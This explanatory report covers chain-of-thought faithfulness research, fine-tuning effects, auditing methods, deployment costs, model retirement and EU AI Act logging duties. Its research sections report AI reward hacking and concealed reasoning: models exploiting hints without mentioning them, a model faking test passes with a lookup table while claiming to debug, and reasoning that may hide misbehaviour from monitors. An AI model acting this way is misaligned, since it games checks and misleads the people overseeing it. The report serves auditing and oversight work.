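Phan and colleagues tested whether the models made silent corrections by ignoring the faulty reasoning and solving the problem again. They hid the question while the model wrote its final answer, and silent corrections still occurred. The corrections also occurred on new problems that the models couldn't have memorised. This supports the idea of an internal error check, although the reasoning may contain enough of the original problem for the model to solve it again.

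Silent correction is much rarer when no errors have been inserted. On ordinary GSM8K and MATH-500 problems, at most 1.9 percent of responses had wrong reasoning followed by a right answer. Models usually repeat the conclusion of their reasoning, so silent correction can't be relied on to fix mistakes they make on their own.

Phan and colleagues studied errors within a single response, not a separate critique followed by a revision. None of these experiments changes the fault stated in a critique and measures whether the revision changes with it, so they provide no direct evidence on separate critiques. The closest comparison is by Stechly and colleagues, who found that identifying the first error helped GPT-4 on Blocksworld but not on graph colouring. However, that feedback came from an outside program.

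A fairly simple test could show directly whether a model's description of a fault affects its revisions. Researchers could take one wrong answer and sample 50 revisions after each of three texts: the model's full critique, the same critique altered to describe a different fault, and the verdict "this is wrong" alone. If 30 revisions succeed after the full critique and 29 after the verdict alone, the description of the fault contributed little to their success. If the revisions address whichever fault the critique describes, the description does affect them.

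### How fine-tuning changes written reasoning

Fine-tuning can make reasoning less faithful even if it makes answers more accurate. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) found little change in GPT-4, but the reasoning of the much smaller Llama 3 8B generally became less faithful after training on two question-answering datasets.

Training examples can affect whether a model's written reasoning matches its answer, even when they hardly affect accuracy. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) trained a model to play chess, first on examples and then by reinforcement learning. Examples that gave only the best move led to the strongest play, but the model's later reasoning often didn't match the move it chose. Examples with sequences of several moves led to comparable play and reasoning that did match.

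Reasoning about images often became less faithful as reinforcement learning on final answers continued, according to *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026). Rewarding models only when their reasoning also supported the answer helped, but training could still settle on shortcuts. In Anthropic's 2025 study, as Young describes it, models that learned to exploit hints for reward during reinforcement learning mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

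Developers can also train for faithfulness, sometimes at a cost. In *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), fine-tuning made reasoning more faithful on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but accuracy fell by about 20 percent. A newer method from Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, works as follows:

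1. The model answers a question with a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and again without it.
2. A second model reads the reasoning from the version with the cue and predicts the answer without it.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the original model rewrites its reasoning to describe the cue's influence correctly.
4. Training makes reasoning that led to correct predictions more likely and reasoning that led to wrong ones less likely.

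The trained model may still follow the professor, but its reasoning should show that it did. The training improved the second model's detection of cues by 35 points, but improved its predictions of answers to related questions, such as the same question with "most" changed to "least", by only 2 points. The training also did not carry over to cues against an answer. The trained model seems to have learned mainly to report one kind of influence, not to describe its reasoning in general.

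Jia and colleagues changed how reinforcement learning updates the weights, but not what it rewards. One version prevents the answer from drawing directly on the prompt during the update, so training strengthens the path through the written reasoning. In one of their tasks, a model can make a faulty program pass the visible tests by storing the expected outputs in a table, while its reasoning describes real debugging. The modified training made such shortcuts easier to see in the reasoning.

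In some papers, "faithful" means that reasoning steps are supported by evidence, rather than that they show how the answer was reached. *FaithRL* (2026) raised the share of supported steps from 51.4 to 82.5 percent, while standard reinforcement learning brought no meaningful improvement. Supported steps make the reasoning easier to check against its sources, but they may still have had no effect on the answer.

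Training pressure on the reasoning text can also make it less informative.

### Inspecting changed weights

Subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives the exact change fine-tuning made, but billions of small differences don't show an auditor what the model learned. With LoRA, the auditor can at least switch the change off and run the original model on the same questions.

*Training data* can reveal wrong answers, private information or examples of bad behaviour. Dionisopoulos and colleagues released theirs, and the OLMo models come with published data, code and weights. But the data show what a model encountered during training, not what it learned. In the chess experiment, the examples that gave only the best move were correct, and the mismatch between reasoning and moves appeared after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning data can be even less informative if they consist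 only of problems and a checker. An auditor would then also need the solutions the model generated during training and their rewards.

*Comparing the behaviour of two versions* shows what changed in practice, but the result depends on what the auditor measures. The two papers by Young illustrate this problem with successive models from the same developers, although those models differ by more than one round of training.

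| Model | Reasoning acknowledged the hint | Hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the visible answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 92.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 43.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 19.6% |

Both newer models mentioned the hint more often in their reasoning. But DeepSeek's newer model left it out of the visible answer far more often, while Qwen's left it out less often. An auditor who checked only the reasoning would conclude that both had improved.

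Behavioural tests also miss rare problems. If a model never misbehaves in 1,000 independent test runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, or 300 cases in 100,000 uses. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. However, if the monitor relied partly on the models' reasoning, Astra may have received fewer flags partly because its reasoning revealed less.

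*Internal activations* are the numbers a network computes while it processes a text. The logit lens translates the activations at each layer into the words they most resemble. Zaman and Srivastava applied it to chains that never mention the professor in the hint, and looked for places inside the network where words such as "professor" still appeared. This can show that information about the hint is present, but not that it affects the answer. To test whether it does, they used causal mediation analysis, which separates a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the written chain. They found that part of the effect can pass through the chain even when the chain doesn't mention the hint.

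Changing the activations gives stronger evidence than reading them. Phan and colleagues subtracted the average activations of ordinary runs from those of runs with silent corrections. Adding the difference to the model's activations made the model better at finding errors, and subtracting it made the model worse. The difference is therefore related to error detection, but they calculated it from runs with inserted arithmetic mistakes, in models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. It may not represent how these models find other kinds of errors, and a later weight update could change it.

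All these internal methods need access to the model's weights or activations. A company that uses a model through a provider's interface usually has neither, so after an update it can compare the model's behaviour with saved results from the old version but can't inspect what changed inside the model.

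## What deployment and regulation show about cost and auditability

Most companies that deploy language models pay to use closed models, whose weights they can't inspect. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams whose agents were in production or pilot use, and 17 of those teams used closed models. They also analysed survey answers about 86 deployed systems. The study gives some idea of which methods developers choose when they have to pay for the system and are responsible for its errors.

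### What developers use

All the survey questions were optional, so the number of answers varies.

| Practice | Share of deployed agents |
|---|---|
| No training of the model's weights | 14 of 20 teams |
| Supervised fine-tuning, always or for some customers | 5 of 20 teams |
| A model trained by reinforcement learning | 1 of 20 teams |
| Prompts written by people, with or without a model's help | 79% of 53 answers |
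| Prompts written by an automatic optimiser | 9% of 53 answers |
| At most ten steps before a person steps in | 68% of 60 answers |
| People check the outputs | 74% of 31 answers |
| A model judges the outputs | 52% of 31 answers |

The teams gave practical reasons for not fine-tuning their models. Training takes a lot of work, and a team has to repeat it when the base model changes. Two teams said that existing models already met their needs. Of the five teams that used supervised fine-tuning, four combined the tuned model with one they had not tuned. Teams that needed fast answers were more likely to train a model, and three of the four with a strict limit on response time had done so.

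Pan and colleagues give no figure for self-critique loops. In the closest practice they describe, a model scores its confidence in each answer, and an expert reviews the low-scoring answers and a random sample of the rest. Every interviewed team that used a model as a judge combined it with human review in this way. If the judge wrongly rejects a correct answer, an expert spends some time reviewing it, whereas in a revision loop the same mistake could lead the model to replace it with a wrong one.

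The sample is not random. Pan and colleagues began with teams in their own professional network, most of them in the Americas, and recruited survey participants through events, an online course and social media. Developers described their own systems, and nobody audited the descriptions. Even in a random sample, a result of 14 teams out of 20 would be compatible with a true share between 46 and 88 percent. The researchers advise against reading the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

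The study also covers only agents that reached deployment. It can't show that simple methods made these agents succeed, because teams whose agents failed may have used the same methods.

Human reviewers also make errors. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) compares three ways of deciding whether a business agent has completed its task. The counts below are the smallest whole numbers that fit the published percentages.

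| Reviewer | Correct verdicts | Completed tasks recognised | Unfinished tasks passed as complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 59 of 78 | 14 of 26 | 7 of 52 |
| Person alone | 53 of 78 | 19 of 26 | 18 of 52 |
| Both together | 64 of 78 | 20 of 26 | 8 of 52 |

A person working alone marked about a third of the unfinished tasks as complete. A person and a model together did best, but if the sample was small, they may have beaten the model alone by only five verdicts. The case study gives no confidence intervals and wasn't a controlled experiment, so the ranking is uncertain.

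### One month's bill

In November 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol both had basic prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's price list. Reasoning counts as output even if the user never sees it, as Adi (2026) notes for Anthropic's thinking tokens in *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026*. OpenAI generally charges the same rate per token at every reasoning level, so a higher level costs more only because the model writes more.

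Consider a company that answers 100,000 customer questions a month. Apart from the token prices, all the figures in this example are invented:

- Each call to an ordinary model includes 2,000 tokens of instructions and examples and a question of 500 tokens.
- An answer takes 300 tokens, and reasoning adds 700.
- In the self-critique loop, the model reasons and answers, writes a critique of 500 tokens, then reasons and answers again. The second call also includes the first answer, and the third includes both the first answer and the critique.
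- The tuned model needs only 200 tokens of instructions and answers without reasoning.
- The training set has 1,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, and training goes through it three times.
- Preparing the data and testing the tuned model takes 100 hours of work at $60 an hour. The company spreads this cost over 12 months.
- A server for an open model costs $2 an hour and runs all month (730 hours).

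| Set-up | Input tokens per question | Output tokens per question | Monthly cost | With cached instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 2,500 | 300 | $800 | $430 |
| Chain of thought | 2,500 | 1,000 | $1,500 | $1,130 |
| Critique and one revision | 8,600 | 2,500 | $4,220 | $3,090 |
| Vote among three chains of thought | 7,500 | 3,000 | $4,500 | $3,370 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 | 700 | 300 | $1,076 | Not applied |
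| Fine-tuned open model on a rented server | 700 | 300 | $1,960 | Not applied |

The first four rows use the prices of Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol. One round of self-critique costs almost as much as three votes.

*Caching* lets a provider reuse text it has already processed. For both models, reading cached text costs $0.10 per million tokens instead of $2. The last column is based on the assumption that every call starts with the same 2,000 tokens and that the company pays OpenAI's price of $2.50 per million tokens to store them again every 30 minutes. This storage costs about $7 a month.

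Caching weakens one of the older arguments for fine-tuning, which is that it shortens prompts. OpenAI once reported that Indeed, a job site, had used fine-tuning to cut its prompts by 80 percent, which reduced cost and delay. In the example, tuning removes 1,800 tokens of instructions from each call. Those tokens cost $360 a month at the full price of $2 per million, but $18 when read from a cache.

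OpenAI charges $25 per million training tokens, $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens for the tuned GPT-4.1. At these rates, training costs $75 and answering the questions costs $570 a month. Most of the fixed cost is the $6,000 for people's work. By the break-even formula, the tuned model recovers its fixed cost after six and a half months compared with chain of thought at full price, or after 11 months if the company caches its instructions.

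The open model's server costs $1,460 a month regardless of how many questions it receives. At 100,000 questions a month, it receives one every 26 seconds on average and probably sits idle much of the time. If the same server could handle a million questions a month, the hosting cost per question would fall from 1.5 cents to 0.15 cents.

The choice of model can affect cost more than the choice of method. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. With the same token counts and no caching, chain of thought on Haiku would cost $75 a month and the full self-critique loop $211. Running the tuned GPT-4.1 would cost more than either, at $570 before training. The company would have to test the set-ups on its own questions to find out which gives more right answers.

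Human review can easily cost more than running the model. If reviewers check 5 percent of the answers, spend two minutes on each and earn $30 an hour, the company pays them $5,000 a month. Checking 4 percent instead would save $1,000 a month, more than the $700 that chain of thought adds to the cost of answering directly. This fits what Pan and colleagues heard from teams whose agents help doctors or senior engineers. Those teams regarded the cost of running the model as negligible compared with the cost of the experts' time.

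### Paying less for slower answers

Anthropic and OpenAI both charge less when customers can wait. Anthropic halves its token prices for batches of requests, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists the same discount for that model. For GPT-6.2 Sol and some other models, OpenAI also offers 30 percent off if customers allow up to two hours for a request, and 40 percent off if they allow up to eight.

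With eight-hour windows, the three steps of a self-critique loop could take a whole day because they run one after another, while three votes could run at the same time and finish within eight hours.

Many deployed agents could tolerate some delay. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 66 percent of the 53 developers who answered allowed response times of minutes or longer, and some of the interviewed teams processed requests hourly or overnight. Customers in a live conversation are less patient. If a model generates 100 tokens a second, the fine-tuned model in the example answers in three seconds, while chain of thought takes ten seconds and the self-critique loop takes 25. Voting also takes about ten seconds if the samples run in parallel.

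### When a provider retires the model

The monthly example assumes that the tuned model lasts a year. For GPT-4.1, this is no longer possible. OpenAI's price list includes fine-tuning only for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, both from April 2025, and marks both as deprecated. OpenAI's deprecation page gives the timetable:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned a model can't start |
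| July 2, 2026 | Customers who haven't used a tuned model in the past 60 days can't train new ones |
| January 6, 2027 | The remaining customers can't start new training jobs |
| January 14, 2027 | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini shut down, along with their tuned versions |

A customer who trained a model on the last possible day would have about a week to use it. If the tuned GPT-4.1 in the example lasted two months instead of 12, it would cost about $3,600 a month instead of $1,076.

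OpenAI told developers in an email, quoted by the software vendor Tessl, that it made the decision because newer models follow instructions and formats much better. This explanation is plausible for tuning that mainly teaches a format or tone, but less so for tasks where a general model lacks the ability, as with Maltese.

Services have different rules for retiring fine-tuned models. Microsoft's Azure retires them on a separate schedule from their base models, according to a copy of its *Model retirements* page. A company that fine-tunes an open model and stores the weights itself doesn't depend on a provider's schedule, but it has to run and secure the model.

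Developers who only write prompts also have to adapt when a provider retires a model. Pan and colleagues describe a team that kept older models running because newer ones broke its agent. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both the old and new models and compare the outputs, speed and cost before switching.

Developers may get little notice before OpenAI retires a model. OpenAI's stated minimum for generally available models is six months, except where safety or compliance requires a faster change. Its table shows that it announced the end of GPT-4.1 on October 14, 2026, only three months ahead. Developers who need a model for longer can ask OpenAI about dedicated capacity, which it offers in some cases.

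### Records for an audit

After a customer complains, an auditor may need to find out what the system did months earlier. Which records the auditor needs depends on the method.

| Method | Keep for each answer | Keep for each version of the system |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Full input, reasoning and answer | Prompt, dated model name, reasoning level and sampling settings |
| Self-consistency | Every sample and the vote count | The above, plus the number of samples and the rule for ties |
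| Self-critique loop | Every draft, critique and tool result in order, and why the loop stopped | All the prompts, the limit on rounds and the rule for failed critiques |
| Fine-tuning | Input, answer and version of the weights | Base model, training data and settings, weights, and test results before and after training |
| Human review | What the reviewer saw, decided and changed | The rule that selects answers for review |

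Some of these records may be unavailable to the company. A customer who tunes GPT-4.1 through OpenAI can keep the training data and test results, but can't run the weights after the shutdown. The reasoning may be missing too. *2025/2026 Complete OpenAI Model Cost Calculator*, an unsigned web page, notes that OpenAI charges for the reasoning tokens of its o-series models but doesn't show them through its API. If the same were true of the models in the monthly example, 70 percent of the output the company pays for when it uses chain of thought would be missing from its log. A provider's summary is worth keeping, but the log should label it as a summary so that nobody mistakes it for the full reasoning.

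Companies should also keep their own copies of prompts and test results. OpenAI plans to shut down its hosted reusable prompts and its evaluation dashboard on November 30, 2026, and tells developers to move the prompts into their own code.

The self-critique loop in the example processes 11,100 tokens per question, or 1.1 billion a month, and storing them is cheap. Anthropic estimates that 10 kilobytes of web text make about 2,500 tokens, so a month's text would take up roughly 4.4 gigabytes. Storing the repeated instructions only once would cut this by more than half.

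Privacy is the harder problem, because a full log would copy any confidential data an agent retrieves. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 69 percent of deployed agents retrieved such data. The company therefore has to limit who can read the log and decide when to delete it.

### Why a complete log is not an explanation

Suppose a company uses a self-critique loop to rank job applicants. The log shows that the model first ranked an applicant third, then mentioned a two-year gap in her employment in its critique, and ranked her fourteenth in its revision. The log alone doesn't establish that the gap caused the lower rank, because a model's written reasoning often leaves out what influenced its answer.

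An auditor can test this by running the case again with the gap removed. The output varies between runs, so each version has to be run many times. If the model ranks the applicant below tenth in 45 of 50 runs with the gap and in 20 of 50 without it, the gap very probably matters. If the applicant ranks below tenth in about 45 runs of both versions, the fault named in the critique made little difference.

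This test needs the exact input, all the prompts and settings, and a model version that still runs. A complete log contains the input, prompts and settings, but once the provider has retired the model, an auditor can only read what happened, not test why it happened. A company that makes decisions people may dispute should therefore run such tests while the model is available and keep the results.

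### Logging under EU law

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems. One example in the Commission's draft guidance is a tool that ranks job applicants, if its scores are the main basis for the decision. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their life. According to *EU AI Act Article 12 delay* (2026), an unsigned blog post, the logs must cover events related to risks and modifications, data for monitoring the system after its release, and data for monitoring its operation. Logs must be kept for at least six months.

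In July 2026, the EU postponed these duties. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses such as employment and education, and August 2, 2028 for safety components in products that already have their own EU rules. The postponement covers the first three sections of Chapter III, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains, and those sections include the logging and retention duties in Articles 12, 19 and 26. The amending regulation, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, doesn't change the wording of those articles.

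| System | Legal duty in the EU | Good practice beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool that ranks job applicants | Automatic event logs from December 2, 2027, kept for at least six months | Start now, and keep every draft and critique for as long as someone can dispute a decision |
| Customer service chatbot with no high-risk use | Tell users that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious; no Article 12 logs | Keep the records that an audit would need |

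None of the three types of data explicitly includes chains of thought, drafts or critiques. A company might have to log a critique that reports a risk, but the legal duty probably doesn't cover every sentence a model writes. The six-month minimum can also be too short. If the system rejects an applicant in January and she complains in September, a company that keeps logs for only six months will have deleted the logs of that decision.

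How a company describes its product can decide whether the duties apply. According to Mayer Brown, the draft guidance counts a product presented as broadly applicable as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses. A system that only prepares information for a human decision may be exempt, but one that gives a specific recommendation isn't. Adding a human reviewer therefore doesn't by itself take a system out of the high-risk category.

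High-risk systems in service before the new dates are exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A company may have to decide whether replacing a retired model or training a new version counts as such a change.

### When fine-tuning makes a company a provider

The AI Act sets separate duties for companies that provide *general-purpose AI models*, meaning models that can do many different tasks. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model could become a provider itself. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original model. Even then, the company has to document only its own changes and the new training data.

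Very little fine-tuning comes close to the threshold. For the same model and similar training, computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. If the original developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, a company would have to train it on about five trillion more to reach the threshold, whereas the monthly example uses three million.

If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, it can use a fixed one. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* gives the fixed figure as a third of 10²⁵ operations for models that pose a "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models, and a third of 10²³ for others.

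The threshold is only a guide. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, what matters is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and some modifications might do so with little computation. Earlier experiments on forgetting suggest that even a small training run can damage safety behaviour. The Commission's guidelines aren't legally binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

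A company can stay far below this threshold and still become the provider of a high-risk *system*. For example, it might turn a general office assistant into a tool that ranks applicants, which could require only a new prompt. Under the revised Article 25, the original provider then has to supply technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody was to turn its product into a high-risk system. A developer should therefore check the supplier's terms before building such a tool.

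### Changing a validated medical device

Medical devices are an example of how these rules work for a product already tested and approved. Suppose a manufacturer sells software that flags urgent cases in radiology reports and counts as a high-risk medical device, and now wants to fine-tune the model on reports from a new hospital.

The AI Act's full high-risk rules apply directly to medical devices. The revised Article 43 lets manufacturers use the assessment procedure in medical device law, but the assessment must also cover the AI Act's requirements, including logging. The Commission has until August 2, 2027 to specify where it will limit requirements that medical device law or similar legislation already covers equally well, so manufacturers can't yet be sure which logging rules will apply to their devices in August 2028.

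It's also unclear how much a manufacturer can change before needing a new assessment under the AI Act. In June 2026, the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on what counts as a "substantial modification", according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). Until they appear, the size of a training run is a poor guide to whether a change is substantial, because a small run could make the software miss a rare emergency, while a larger one might only change how it formats its output.

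A manufacturer that uses prompts instead of fine-tuning may still have to change its approved product if the software depends on a hosted model, because the provider can retire that model. The revised Article 25 requires the manufacturer of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance. The manufacturer would be wise to include the model's retirement date in that agreement, or to use an open model whose weights it can keep.

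Whatever the law eventually requires, the manufacturer should test the old and new versions on the same reports, including some from the original hospitals and some rare emergencies. Even if the new version flags 96 percent of urgent cases instead of 94, it may miss some that the old version caught, and the manufacturer needs to examine those before release. It should also keep the old version available so that hospitals can return to it if the new one fails.
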